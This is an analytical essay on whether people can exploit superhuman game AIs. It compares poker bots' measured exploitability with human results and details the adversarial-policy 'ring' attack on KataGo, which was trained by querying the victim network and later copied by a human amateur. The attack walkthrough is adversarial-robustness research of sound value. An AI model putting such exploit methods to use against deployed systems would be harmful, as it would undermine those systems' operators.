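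This is a good defence of the rating as a measure of how AlphaStar did in those 90 games, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The advantage of surprise wears off, and a newcomer's rating then depends on how well they adjust once opponents have seen their favourite strategies. TLO, a well-known professional whose style anyone could look up, earned the 6,336 rating over 200 games. AlphaStar played only 30 games per race and would never have adjusted to its opponents.

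AlphaStar also had the advantage of surprise. It had never faced its individual opponents, but it was first trained to imitate 971,000 human games, all by players in roughly the top fifth of the ladder, and then trained further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. Its opponents had seen little or nothing of how AlphaStar plays. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised DeepMind, called its style "unimaginably unusual". Some of its wins may have come from that unfamiliarity, an advantage that would have faded as players got used to its style, even if they never found a specific exploit.

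Blizzard's model gives a rough idea of how far the ratings would have fallen if opponents had learned AlphaStar's weaknesses. If players with the same rating as the Protoss agent had learned to win 70% of their games against it instead of 50%, its effective rating would have dropped by about 300 points to 5,975. According to the percentiles in the paper, that is still better than about 99.8% of ranked players. If they had learned to win 90%, its effective rating would have dropped by about 730 points to 5,545, which is still better than about 99.5%.

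So even a severe exploit might barely have changed the percentage in the headlines. AlphaStar's rank would have changed much more, from about 60th in Europe to about 160th in the milder case and 440th in the worse one, which is well outside Grandmaster. The calculation assumes that preparation gains every player the same number of points. A trick that ordinary players could copy would do far more damage, because the agent would also start losing to people hundreds of points below it.

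It seems more likely to me than not that AlphaStar's performance would have fallen as opponents learned its weaknesses, but the fall could have been anything from trivial to enormous. MaNa's win shows that one prototype had a serious weakness, and the ladder replays suggest that later versions had some too. Neither shows that a prepared player could have beaten the final version most of the time. DeepMind had also included agents in the training league solely to find weaknesses in the main agents, which may have removed many of the easier exploits.

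None of AlphaStar's reported tests let the public play the same known version repeatedly over a long period. Players faced a different agent each game in the December matches, AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, and BlizzCon lasted two days. The material DeepMind released with the paper includes replays and pseudocode but not the trained agents, so players could study AlphaStar's games but not practise against it.

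DeepMind could easily have tested this directly by revealing the accounts after the anonymous games, keeping the agents fixed and letting the same players face them again for a month or two. The difference between the agents' ratings before and after would have measured how much preparation helped the players. The Generals.io agent remained strong after this kind of practice by that game's best human player, but AlphaStar was never tested this way.

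## Whether weaknesses measured in poker bots turn into human winnings

Nobody measured how exploitable AlphaStar was, so it is hard to say how much prepared opponents would have won from it. Poker researchers have measured exploitability for several of their programs, some of which also played professionals or the public, which makes it possible to compare what a program could lose with what people actually won. People have usually won a small fraction of the possible amount, and often nothing.

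### Thecount against PsOpti

PsOpti was an early family of programs for heads-up limit hold'em. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues shrank the game by a factor of 100 billion, partly by sorting hands into six or seven groups, and solved the smaller version. The resulting policy was fixed, regardless of how the opponent played.

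Their 2003 paper describes a match of 7,030 hands between the version called PsOpti1 and Gautam Rao, a professional known online as "thecount". Rao usually won by betting so aggressively that opponents gave up. PsOpti1 kept calling him with hands as weak as a jack high. Rao also had a long run of bad cards, which he thought made him play worse, and after about 3,700 hands he was 200 big blinds behind. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.)

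He stopped to work out what was going wrong. When he came back he bet less aggressively, and he won about 600 big blinds in the next 1,100 hands, though he attributed some of that to good cards. He also knew that PsOpti1 did not model its opponents, which let him probe it methodically. He could try the same thing over and over because PsOpti1 could not detect the repetition and exploit it, as a good human would.

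Rao finished roughly 340 big blinds ahead, or 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/g). Professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin. But Billings and colleagues put the typical swing on a single hand at about 6 big blinds, so the standard error over the whole match was

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{7{,}030}} \approx 0.072 \text{ big blinds} = 72 \text{ mbb/g}.$$

A player with no edge would do as well as Rao about a quarter of the time. His results after the break were better, about 160 mbb/g over the last 3,330 hands, but even that would happen by luck about one time in 16. So the best-known case of a person adapting to a poker bot is not statistically conclusive, as Billings and colleagues acknowledge.

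They nevertheless came to believe that a poker master could eventually win 200 mbb/g or more from these programs. The master would need to understand how the program worked, which is hard to learn from playing it because it randomises its choices. Darse Billings, the lead author and a poker master himself, had that understanding and won 228 mbb/g over 2,872 hands against PsOpti1, just over two standard errors above zero. Against another version, PsOpti2, he won 17 mbb/g in his first 1,147 hands and 170 mbb/g in the next 2,880. Luck could easily explain the difference, although it looks like learning.

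Most people learned much less. More than 100 volunteers played the programs on a public web page, and PsOpti1's opponents lost an average of 57 mbb/g over 46,479 hands, even with Rao and Billings included. One experienced player complained after a 1,000-hand loss that "the bot has me figured out now", although it wasn't modelling him.

People can win far more from a poker bot with cruder flaws. Poki, an older Alberta program built on expert rules and simulations, consistently lost over 800 mbb/g to a poker master in heads-up play, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

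### How many hands it takes to notice an edge

Suppose a person really is 50 mbb/g better than a bot. If results vary by $\sigma$ big blinds from hand to hand, the average over $n$ hands has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an edge of $\delta$ big blinds per hand to stand two standard errors above zero, the person must play

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

hands. In limit hold'em, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, use a standard deviation of 5 big blinds, which gives

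$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 5}{0.05}\right)^2 = 40{,}000.$$

The swings are larger in no-limit. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, tested a no-limit program of that name against 33 professionals. The margins of error for the players who completed 3,000 hands imply a standard deviation of about 16 to 28 big blinds. With a value of 20,

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 20}{0.05}\right)^2 = 640{,}000.$$

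Hands in the DeepStack study took about 45 seconds on average, so a person playing one hand at a time would need about 7,900 hours, or four years of full-time work, for a 50% chance of the edge showing up at two standard errors. An 80% chance would require about twice as many hands.

Researchers can use fewer hands with a method called AIVAT, which uses the bot's known probabilities to remove much of the luck from the results. In the DeepStack study, it cut the standard deviation by 85%, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about 44. Martin Sturc, the highest-ranked participant, won 515 mbb/g in chips from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 mbb/g. A person at home who doesn't know the bot's probabilities can't make this correction, and might reasonably conclude from a result like Sturc's that they had found an exploit.

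If people could exploit a weakness as large as 3,000 mbb/g, they would need only about 180 hands to confirm their edge, which is a little over two hours of play.

### Local best response

Weaknesses of that size do exist in no-limit programs. Lisý and Bowling's attacker, which they call local best response, finds them by using its access to the target's strategy to work out what the target is probably holding. It proceeds as follows:

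1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the target, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the target would have taken that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. For each available action, calculate the average winnings on the assumption that neither player bets again afterwards.
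4. Take the action with the highest average, or fold if none is above zero.

Say the pot holds $P$ chips, the attacker must add $c$ to stay in, and it would win a showdown with probability $w$. Calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

If the attacker raises by $a$, the target folds with probability $f$. When the target doesn't fold, it tends to hold better cards, so the attacker's chance of winning changes to $w'$. Raising is worth

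$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

As an invented example, take a pot of 10 big blinds with nothing to call and a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. A bet of 10 makes the target fold 40% of the time and leaves the attacker with a 35% chance against the remaining hands, so it is worth

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0.35 \times 20 - 0.65 \times 10) = 4.3.$$

The attacker therefore bets, although it will usually lose if the target calls.

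A perfect opponent would look further ahead than this attacker and could win more, so the target may be more exploitable than the attacker's winnings suggest. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 mbb as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g.

| Target | Most that local best response won (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
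| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,789 |
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5,062 |
| DeepStack (2016) | Nothing; it lost over 350 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where both lost to their rivals by less than 24 mbb/g. But both lost more to this attacker than they would have by folding every hand.

The attacker won most when it only checked or called until the fourth shared card and then started betting. With the same choice of bets, it won 763 mbb/g from Slumbot by betting from the start and 3,763 mbb/g by waiting. A person could copy the waiting. But the attacker still won 522 mbb/g from Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling let it only call or fold, and a person who doesn't know what Slumbot is likely to hold couldn't choose between the two nearly as well.

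The competition programs seem to be weak mainly because they group similar hands together. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 mbb/g when it used only those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it used others, which the program had to treat as the nearest size its strategy covered.

DeepStack avoids both problems by working out a new strategy at each decision from the actual cards and bets. Moravčík and colleagues tried several versions of the attacker against it, and all of them lost. Those losses are weak evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit, because Lisý and Bowling's test program also beat the attacker when both used only the planned bet sizes, even though a full best response restricted to those sizes would have won 90 mbb/g from the test program. DeepStack's theoretical guarantee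 of low exploitability doesn't apply either, because the proof's conditions don't hold when DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, as it does to play at human speed. The losses do suggest that finding DeepStack's weaknesses would take a better attacker than the one that beat the competition programs.

### What people won from exploitable programs

Polaris, another Alberta program for limit hold'em, allows the most direct comparison because researchers later calculated its exploitability exactly. A perfect opponent would win 276 mbb/g from the 2007 version. That year it played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in separate rooms. Both rooms used the same cards with the sides reversed, which cancels some of the luck.

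According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the professionals finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands with a $10 big blind. That lead was at most 10 mbb/g and was not statistically significant. The university's live blog quotes Eslami as telling the crowd that "this was not a win", partly because the program had a glitch in one session. The following year's version narrowly beat its human opponents even though it was still exploitable for 235 mbb/g.

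In no-limit poker, the closest comparison is Claudico, which Carnegie Mellon University entered against four professionals in 2015, with each playing 20,000 hands. The university reported that Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482. Together they won 91 mbb/g. Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* treated this as a human victory, but the university called it a statistical tie. The university's view is reasonable, because with a standard deviation of 20 big blinds per hand, evenly matched humans would do this well about one time in ten.

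Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, but it belonged to the same family as the programs that lost over 3,000 mbb/g to their attacker. If it was similarly weak, four of the best players in the world won about 3% of what was available from it, even if luck played no part.

People win so little partly because many of the bots' weaknesses lose no chips against ordinary good play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an action that an equilibrium strategy would never choose, such as calling with a hopeless hand, which loses chips even to an opponent who isn't looking for mistakes. The second is choosing reasonable actions at the wrong rates, such as bluffing slightly too often, which loses chips only to an opponent who adjusts.

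Matches between programs suggest that much of the weakness comes from taking actions at the wrong rates. Cepheus, a nearly perfect limit program, won only 26 mbb/g from Polaris 2007, about a tenth of what a best response would have won. Hyperborean 2009 was more exploitable than the previous year's version (441 mbb/g against 267), but it lost slightly less to Cepheus. A human who plays well against such a program without discovering which rates are wrong should expect, at best, winnings closer to those of Cepheus than to those of a best response.

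A measured weakness is difficult to turn into winnings when the errors are small and spread across thousands of situations. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) includes opponents like this in a test of exploiting programs at the toy game Leduc hold'em. Each opponent deviates a little from equilibrium at every decision, so it makes no single large blunder, yet a best response would win 0.20 to 1.84 chips per hand. One method in the comparison resembles what Rao did. It mostly plays an equilibrium strategy, tests a suspected weakness at a rate of 0.1, and switches to full exploitation only when the test hands have made money.

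Dota 2 gives players much clearer feedback than poker does. Someone who lures away the one-on-one bot's creeps can see within minutes that it isn't responding. A poker player can find the right counter-strategy, lose 300 big blinds to bad cards and abandon the strategy.

### Libratus and the overnight repairs

In January 2017, four heads-up specialists spent 20 days looking for weaknesses in Libratus, Claudico's successor. Two of them, Les and Kim, had also played Claudico. The four reportedly pooled their findings each night, even though they were competing with each other for prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the split of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

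Libratus changed while the professionals searched for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it played the early betting rounds from a stored plan that covered only certain bet sizes. If a professional bet an amount between two of these sizes, Libratus rounded it to a nearby one and responded as if the pot were slightly smaller or larger than it was. An opponent who chose the amounts with the largest rounding errors could gain a little each time.

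Such errors can lose a program a lot of money. When Brown and Sandholm left one bet size out of a program's plan for a small poker game, rounding that bet to a size in the plan made the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Computing a new response to the missing bet reduced this to 119 mbb/g. Libratus computed new responses in the later rounds, but doing so in the first round would have taken too much computation.

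Each night, Libratus filled gaps in its planned strategy. To choose which to fill first, it ranked the professionals' first-round bets by how often they had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the plan. It then calculated responses to the highest-ranked bets and added those that were ready by morning. The new responses approximated an equilibrium strategy rather than targeting these four players' habits, so they would work against anyone.

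Libratus won by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands. Card Player reports that Les lost 880,097 chips, Jimmy Chou 522,857, Daniel McAulay 277,657 and Kim 85,649. Kim was ahead for much of the match. If he played a quarter of the hands, he lost about 29 mbb/g, which is too little to distinguish from breaking even, so he may have been about as good as Libratus or lucky.

The match is good evidence that specialists could not beat a program that kept closing the gaps they found. It doesn't tell us whether they could have beaten a frozen Libratus, which would be the fairer comparison with OpenAI Five in the Arena. The repairs covered only certain bet sizes in the first round, and Brown and Sandholm did not run a second match without them. The large margin suggests that the repairs were not the main reason Libratus won, but this is a guess. (Whether repairs also hold in other games is a separate question.)

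The professionals who played DeepStack a few weeks earlier had less chance to find exploits. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, and only 11 of the 33 finished. DeepStack beat the group by 486 mbb/g after AIVAT's correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in heads-up no-limit, so the larger margin doesn't mean DeepStack was stronger than Libratus.

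### Cepheus, with its strategy on display

Cepheus has practically no weaknesses to exploit. Bowling and colleagues trained it on the full game of heads-up limit hold'em, without grouping hands, using a cluster of 200 computers for 68.5 days. They then calculated its exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

To explain how small this is, they imagine an opponent who knows the best response to Cepheus, never makes a mistake and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds, luck could still hide an edge of

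$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds},$$

or about 1 mbb/g. The perfect opponent would have at least a one in 20 chance of dying behind.

In January 2015 the researchers put Cepheus on a website where anyone could play it and look up what it would do in any situation. Neither OpenAI Five's opponents nor Rao had anything like this. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played about 3.56 million hands, and Cepheus won by 170 mbb/g.

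Most visitors were casual players, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five groups by results and the other half to measure how each group did, so the luck that put a player in the top group did not also count toward its score. From worst to best, the groups lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g.

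Even the top fifth of these regular players lost more to Cepheus than any of the older programs did. PsOpti4, a later version of the program that Rao played, lost 75 mbb/g, and Polaris 2007 lost 26. The players lost more through their mistakes than these programs lost through their flaws, even though researchers regarded the programs as badly exploitable. This makes the absence of large human wins elsewhere less surprising, since a player must stop losing chips through ordinary mistakes before a bot's weaknesses can produce a profit.

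The Cepheus experiment shows only that people don't beat a program that is almost impossible to beat. If the researchers had also put Polaris on the same website and displayed its strategy too, they could have seen whether people with full information could win some of the 276 mbb/g.

The table compares measured weaknesses with human results. Positive human results mean that the people won.

| Program | Game | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Human result (mbb/g) |
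|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti1 | Limit | No figure found | +48 for Rao, not significant |
| Polaris 2007 | Limit | 276 | At most +10, not significant |
| Cepheus | Limit | 0.986 | −87 for the top fifth of regular players |
| Claudico | No-limit | Not tested, but over 3,000 for similar programs | +91, not significant |
| Slumbot (2016) | No-limit | At least 4,020 | No record found |
| DeepStack | No-limit | Unknown; local best response found nothing | −486 |
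| Libratus | No-limit | No figure found for the full game | −147 |

### Slumbot and the language models

Slumbot would be the best public test of whether people can exploit a weak no-limit program. Its creator, Eric Jackson, released a public interface in 2021 that lets researchers and hobbyists run their own programs against it. Provost and colleagues warn that its limited set of bet sizes leaves it open to exploits. No reliable record of how people have done against it has turned up, so it is unclear whether a human has ever exploited it.

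Evidence from other programs is similar to that from limit poker. GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The win was decisive, but the margin was only about 5% of what local best response won from the 2016 version of Slumbot. GTO Wizard AI tries to play an equilibrium strategy and doesn't adjust to its opponent, so it leaves most of Slumbot's weakness unexploited.

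Some recent reports of wins against Slumbot are probably luck. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine language models each played 100 hands against it, and seven finished ahead. The biggest winner, at 2,785 mbb/g, was a very small model whose output often contained no readable action. With a standard deviation of 20 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 100 hands is 2,000 mbb/g, so chance could easily produce this result. *Game Arena* (2026) reports that another recent benchmark used roughly 3,800 hands per model, which would still leave a standard error of over 300 mbb/g. *Game Arena* itself has models play each set of cards from both sides, which reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

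More careful tests show that language models have become respectable players. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI and corrected the results for luck. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/g and GPT-5.3 lost 160. In *PokerSkill* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a set of written poker rules lost 57, much less than Slumbot's 194.

These scores don't show that the models are hard to exploit, because GTO Wizard AI punishes actions that lose chips outright but doesn't adjust when an opponent makes reasonable plays at the wrong rates. Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable" because they hardly vary their play. For example, before the first shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 reraises only when it holds one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it does.

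A person could find that habit without a computer, and it may be more useful at the table than Slumbot's much larger measured weakness. The size of a weakness matters less to human players than whether it is a pattern they can notice and remember. Nobody appears to have tested this by having good players play several thousand hands against an unchanged language model.

### Why the guarantee needs two players

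All these measurements come from heads-up (two-player) poker. An equilibrium strategy's guarantee depends on having only two players, because each player's loss is then the other's equal gain. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a program that learns to exploit weak play, notes that exploitability is well defined because of this two-player structure.

With three players, the guarantee fails. In a made-up game, each player puts in one chip and secretly picks heads or tails. A player whose pick differs from the other two takes all three chips, and if all three match, they get their chips back. Picking at random is an equilibrium strategy for each player, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two players agree that one will always pick heads and the other tails, the third player matches one of them every time and loses a chip in every game. This happens even though the third player is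 still picking at random, and no other strategy would do better.

At a poker table with more than two players, a bad player can make a mediocre one look good by handing over chips, even without an agreement between them. Brown and Sandholm give this, along with the possibility of collusion, as a reason for studying heads-up (two-player) play. The methods for computing strategies also have weaker guarantees at larger tables. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) points out that the standard algorithms are certain to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games.

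Facebook AI (2019) announced that its program Pluribus, which learned through self-play, had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* gives its margin as 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands, played over 12 days against five professionals at a time. That is too few hands to establish such a small edge from the raw chip count, so the result presumably depends on a correction for luck. In another format, the professional Chris Ferguson played against five copies of Pluribus and lost 25 mbb/g.

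Noam Brown, who co-created Pluribus and Libratus, told Discover that Pluribus beats elite players "even when they have time to observe the bot's strategy and adapt to it". The Pluribus test lasted twelve days, longer than the Arena, but its 10,000 hands gave players little to learn from by poker standards. Cepheus has a calculated limit on what any opponent can win from it, whereas the case that nobody can exploit Pluribus rests on its results against the people who have tried.

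## How a human beat a Go program far stronger than any player

KataGo had a single large weakness that a person could trigger on purpose, whereas the weaknesses in the best poker programs are mostly too small and scattered for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot by getting it to make the same mistake repeatedly. He learned of the mistake by studying the games of a second Go program, which his team had trained to look for weaknesses.

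KataGo had far more strength and search than it needed to beat the best humans, so it is a good test of whether enough of both will remove every exploit a person can use.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search adds one position at a time to a tree, and each addition counts as a visit. To decide which branch to follow on its own turns, it picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

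$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that KataGo's neural network gives the move. $S$ and $S(c)$ are the numbers of visits to the current position and to the move, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. The search uses the same network on the opponent's turns, so it assumes that the opponent plays like KataGo.

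Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is about 650 rating points above the top-ranked player, enough to win about 98% of games. They based these estimates on indirect comparisons between programs, and their own attack shows that such comparisons can be misleading.

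"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

An ordinary search is bad at setting traps because it assumes that the opponent will see them. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's search so that, on KataGo's turns, it drew a move at random using the probabilities from KataGo's own network. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trap wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply. An ordinary search that finds the reply values the trap at zero. If KataGo's network plays the reply only 5% of the time, the modified search values the trap at

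$$0.05 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95.$$

This method assumes KataGo plays without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. The team also tried a more exact version that runs KataGo's full search on each of its turns, but this multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits.

The attacker's network started with random weights. It would have lost nearly every game against the finished KataGo and had few wins to learn from, much like the chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions that KataGo's developers had published, switching to a later version once it was winning more than half of its games. When it could beat the latest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits in steps, eventually to 131,072 per move.

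Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a graphics processor commonly used for AI. The team's first successful attacker took 20.4 days (0.13% as much). Its second took 2,223 days (14%), which is still about six years on one processor, and needed about a million games. An earlier version of the second attacker used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo and already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

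### The early pass

The team first reported success in a 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The attacker in that paper takes one corner of the board and scatters weak stones over the rest. KataGo surrounds these stones and could easily capture them, but it passes before doing so. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game.

FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker wins under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple scoring system for computer Go. The attacker gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for the territory where the attacker's stones remain.

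This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points but lost by 86.

At the end of a game, people normally agree on which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting. Many readers thought the attacker had won on a technicality. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the user ChristianKl argued that KataGo would have won these games under any rules that humans use. On this account, KataGo was doing what its users wanted, and the researchers had tested it on something nobody cares about. Pelrine, another early critic, suspected in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that the attack was aimed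 less at KataGo than at how its developers had documented and implemented the rules.

Adam Gleave replied in the same Reddit thread that his team had not changed KataGo's scoring rules. KataGo had trained under many rule sets, including the one in the test, and the network receives the current rules as an input. Its training rules let it leave enemy stones uncaptured only where they could not survive even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row, which was not the case for the stones in these games. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents.

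The reply shows that the test was fair, because KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. But the critics were right that the weakness hardly mattered in practice. Another LessWrong user, gjm, corrected several of ChristianKl's claims about the rules but still saw no fault in KataGo's training, since a little search is enough to show that passing loses. At 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when it used the more exact search. At 16 visits, even the exact version won only 8% of games, and from 32 visits it could not exploit KataGo at all. The workshop paper had reported a win rate above 50% against a nearly superhuman KataGo, but the team later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

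Without search, one earlier version of KataGo made the same mistake even against a program that played random legal moves, and it lost every game. Searching with just four visits per move made it much harder to beat and removed this exploit.

### How the ring attack works

Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while its moves could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training and got an attacker that wins in a completely different way, whether or not KataGo is allowed to pass.

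The new attack, which they call cyclic, depends on liberties, the empty points next to a group that an opponent must fill to capture it. In one game that the team analysed, the attack went as follows:

1. At move 20, the attacker started a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the attacker mostly played near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo.
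2. KataGo surrounded the small group, and its surrounding stones gradually joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the attacker slowly built a second wall outside the ring, which trapped KataGo's stones between this wall and the small group. KataGo was far ahead and often played elsewhere.
4. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, when the attacker closed the last way out. The team's Go expert thought that a human who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.
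5. The attacker filled the ring's remaining liberties and captured it, which won the game.

KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. In games like this, this estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. The attacker needs enough room to build the ring, and the attack succeeds only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

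The table gives the results against KataGo with passing allowed. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps but would be an impractical defence. KataGo still lost most of the games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

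More search did correct some of KataGo's individual mistakes. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to avoid losing to an earlier version of the attacker. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. After training against opponents that searched more, the attacker set deeper traps, in which KataGo's fatal mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it failed to find the right move even with a billion visits.

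More search helps less than one might expect because KataGo uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, a move that saves it appears to gain nothing. The search has to reach the capture itself, or a position close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate correctly.

More training didn't reliably protect KataGo either. As the attacker improved against later versions of KataGo, its win rate against a very early version fell. The team's expert didn't think this early version could detect the traps. It often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. KataGo had presumably stopped making such moves because they lose points in normal games.

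### An attacker that loses to novices

The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and he beat the pass attacker by more than 250 points in both of their games, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also let the public play the ring attacker on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, roughly novice level.

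The attacker may have lost to novices partly because its search modeled them as KataGo, so it chose moves meant to exploit KataGo rather than a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have made much difference, since the attacker also does poorly against some versions of KataGo that it didn't train on. Either way, the losses confirm that the attacker beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

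### Other programs with the same weakness

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs running at superhuman settings. Wang argued, in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), that even 3.5% is a lot. On the usual rating scale, a player who wins that often is behind by

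$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576 \text{ points}.$$

Someone that far below the world's top player would still be in the top 250, yet this attacker loses to Wang. Wang said the attacker also won these games with the ring attack. It might have done better if its search had modelled the right opponent, since the search predicted KataGo's moves and the opponent kept playing different ones.

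David Wu, KataGo's creator, added in the same discussion that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo had all misjudged ring positions very badly when he tested them. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili seemed to show the same problem in Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese programs. Misjudging a prepared position doesn't prove that an opponent could create it in a real game, but Wang and colleagues later reported that people had used the attack to beat FineArt, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another program, Sai.

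The weakness extends beyond KataGo and seems to be common among programs that learned Go through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Keeping a program's code and network secret may therefore offer little protection, because an attacker can practise on a public program with the same flaw.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He learned the attack by studying the attacker's game records, then played without computer help. Mezha.Media, relaying a Financial Times report, quotes him saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

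| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 (a KataGo bot) | Even games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won every game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the example game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won the example game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the one even game that Pelrine lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

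Pelrine's most remarkable wins were the handicap games, in which he gave nine extra stones to a bot that was already far better than him at normal Go. Extra stones are moves that the weaker player gets before the game starts, and a top human with nine of them would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Pelrine could still win because an early lead of that size makes little difference once a player can count on capturing a huge group.

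These results show that the exploit was repeatable. Fifteen games are too few to estimate his win rate precisely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. He won a smaller share of his games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, so the method may have been less reliable against that program, but nine games are too few to tell.

KataGo's developers had begun training it on ring positions in December 2022, but the version Pelrine played on KGS may not have had that training. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player called gennan supposed that the KGS bots had not yet received the new networks.

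### Whether the computer deserves the credit

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* says that Pelrine won "without further computer help". A computer had found the plan he used, but nobody gave him moves during the games.

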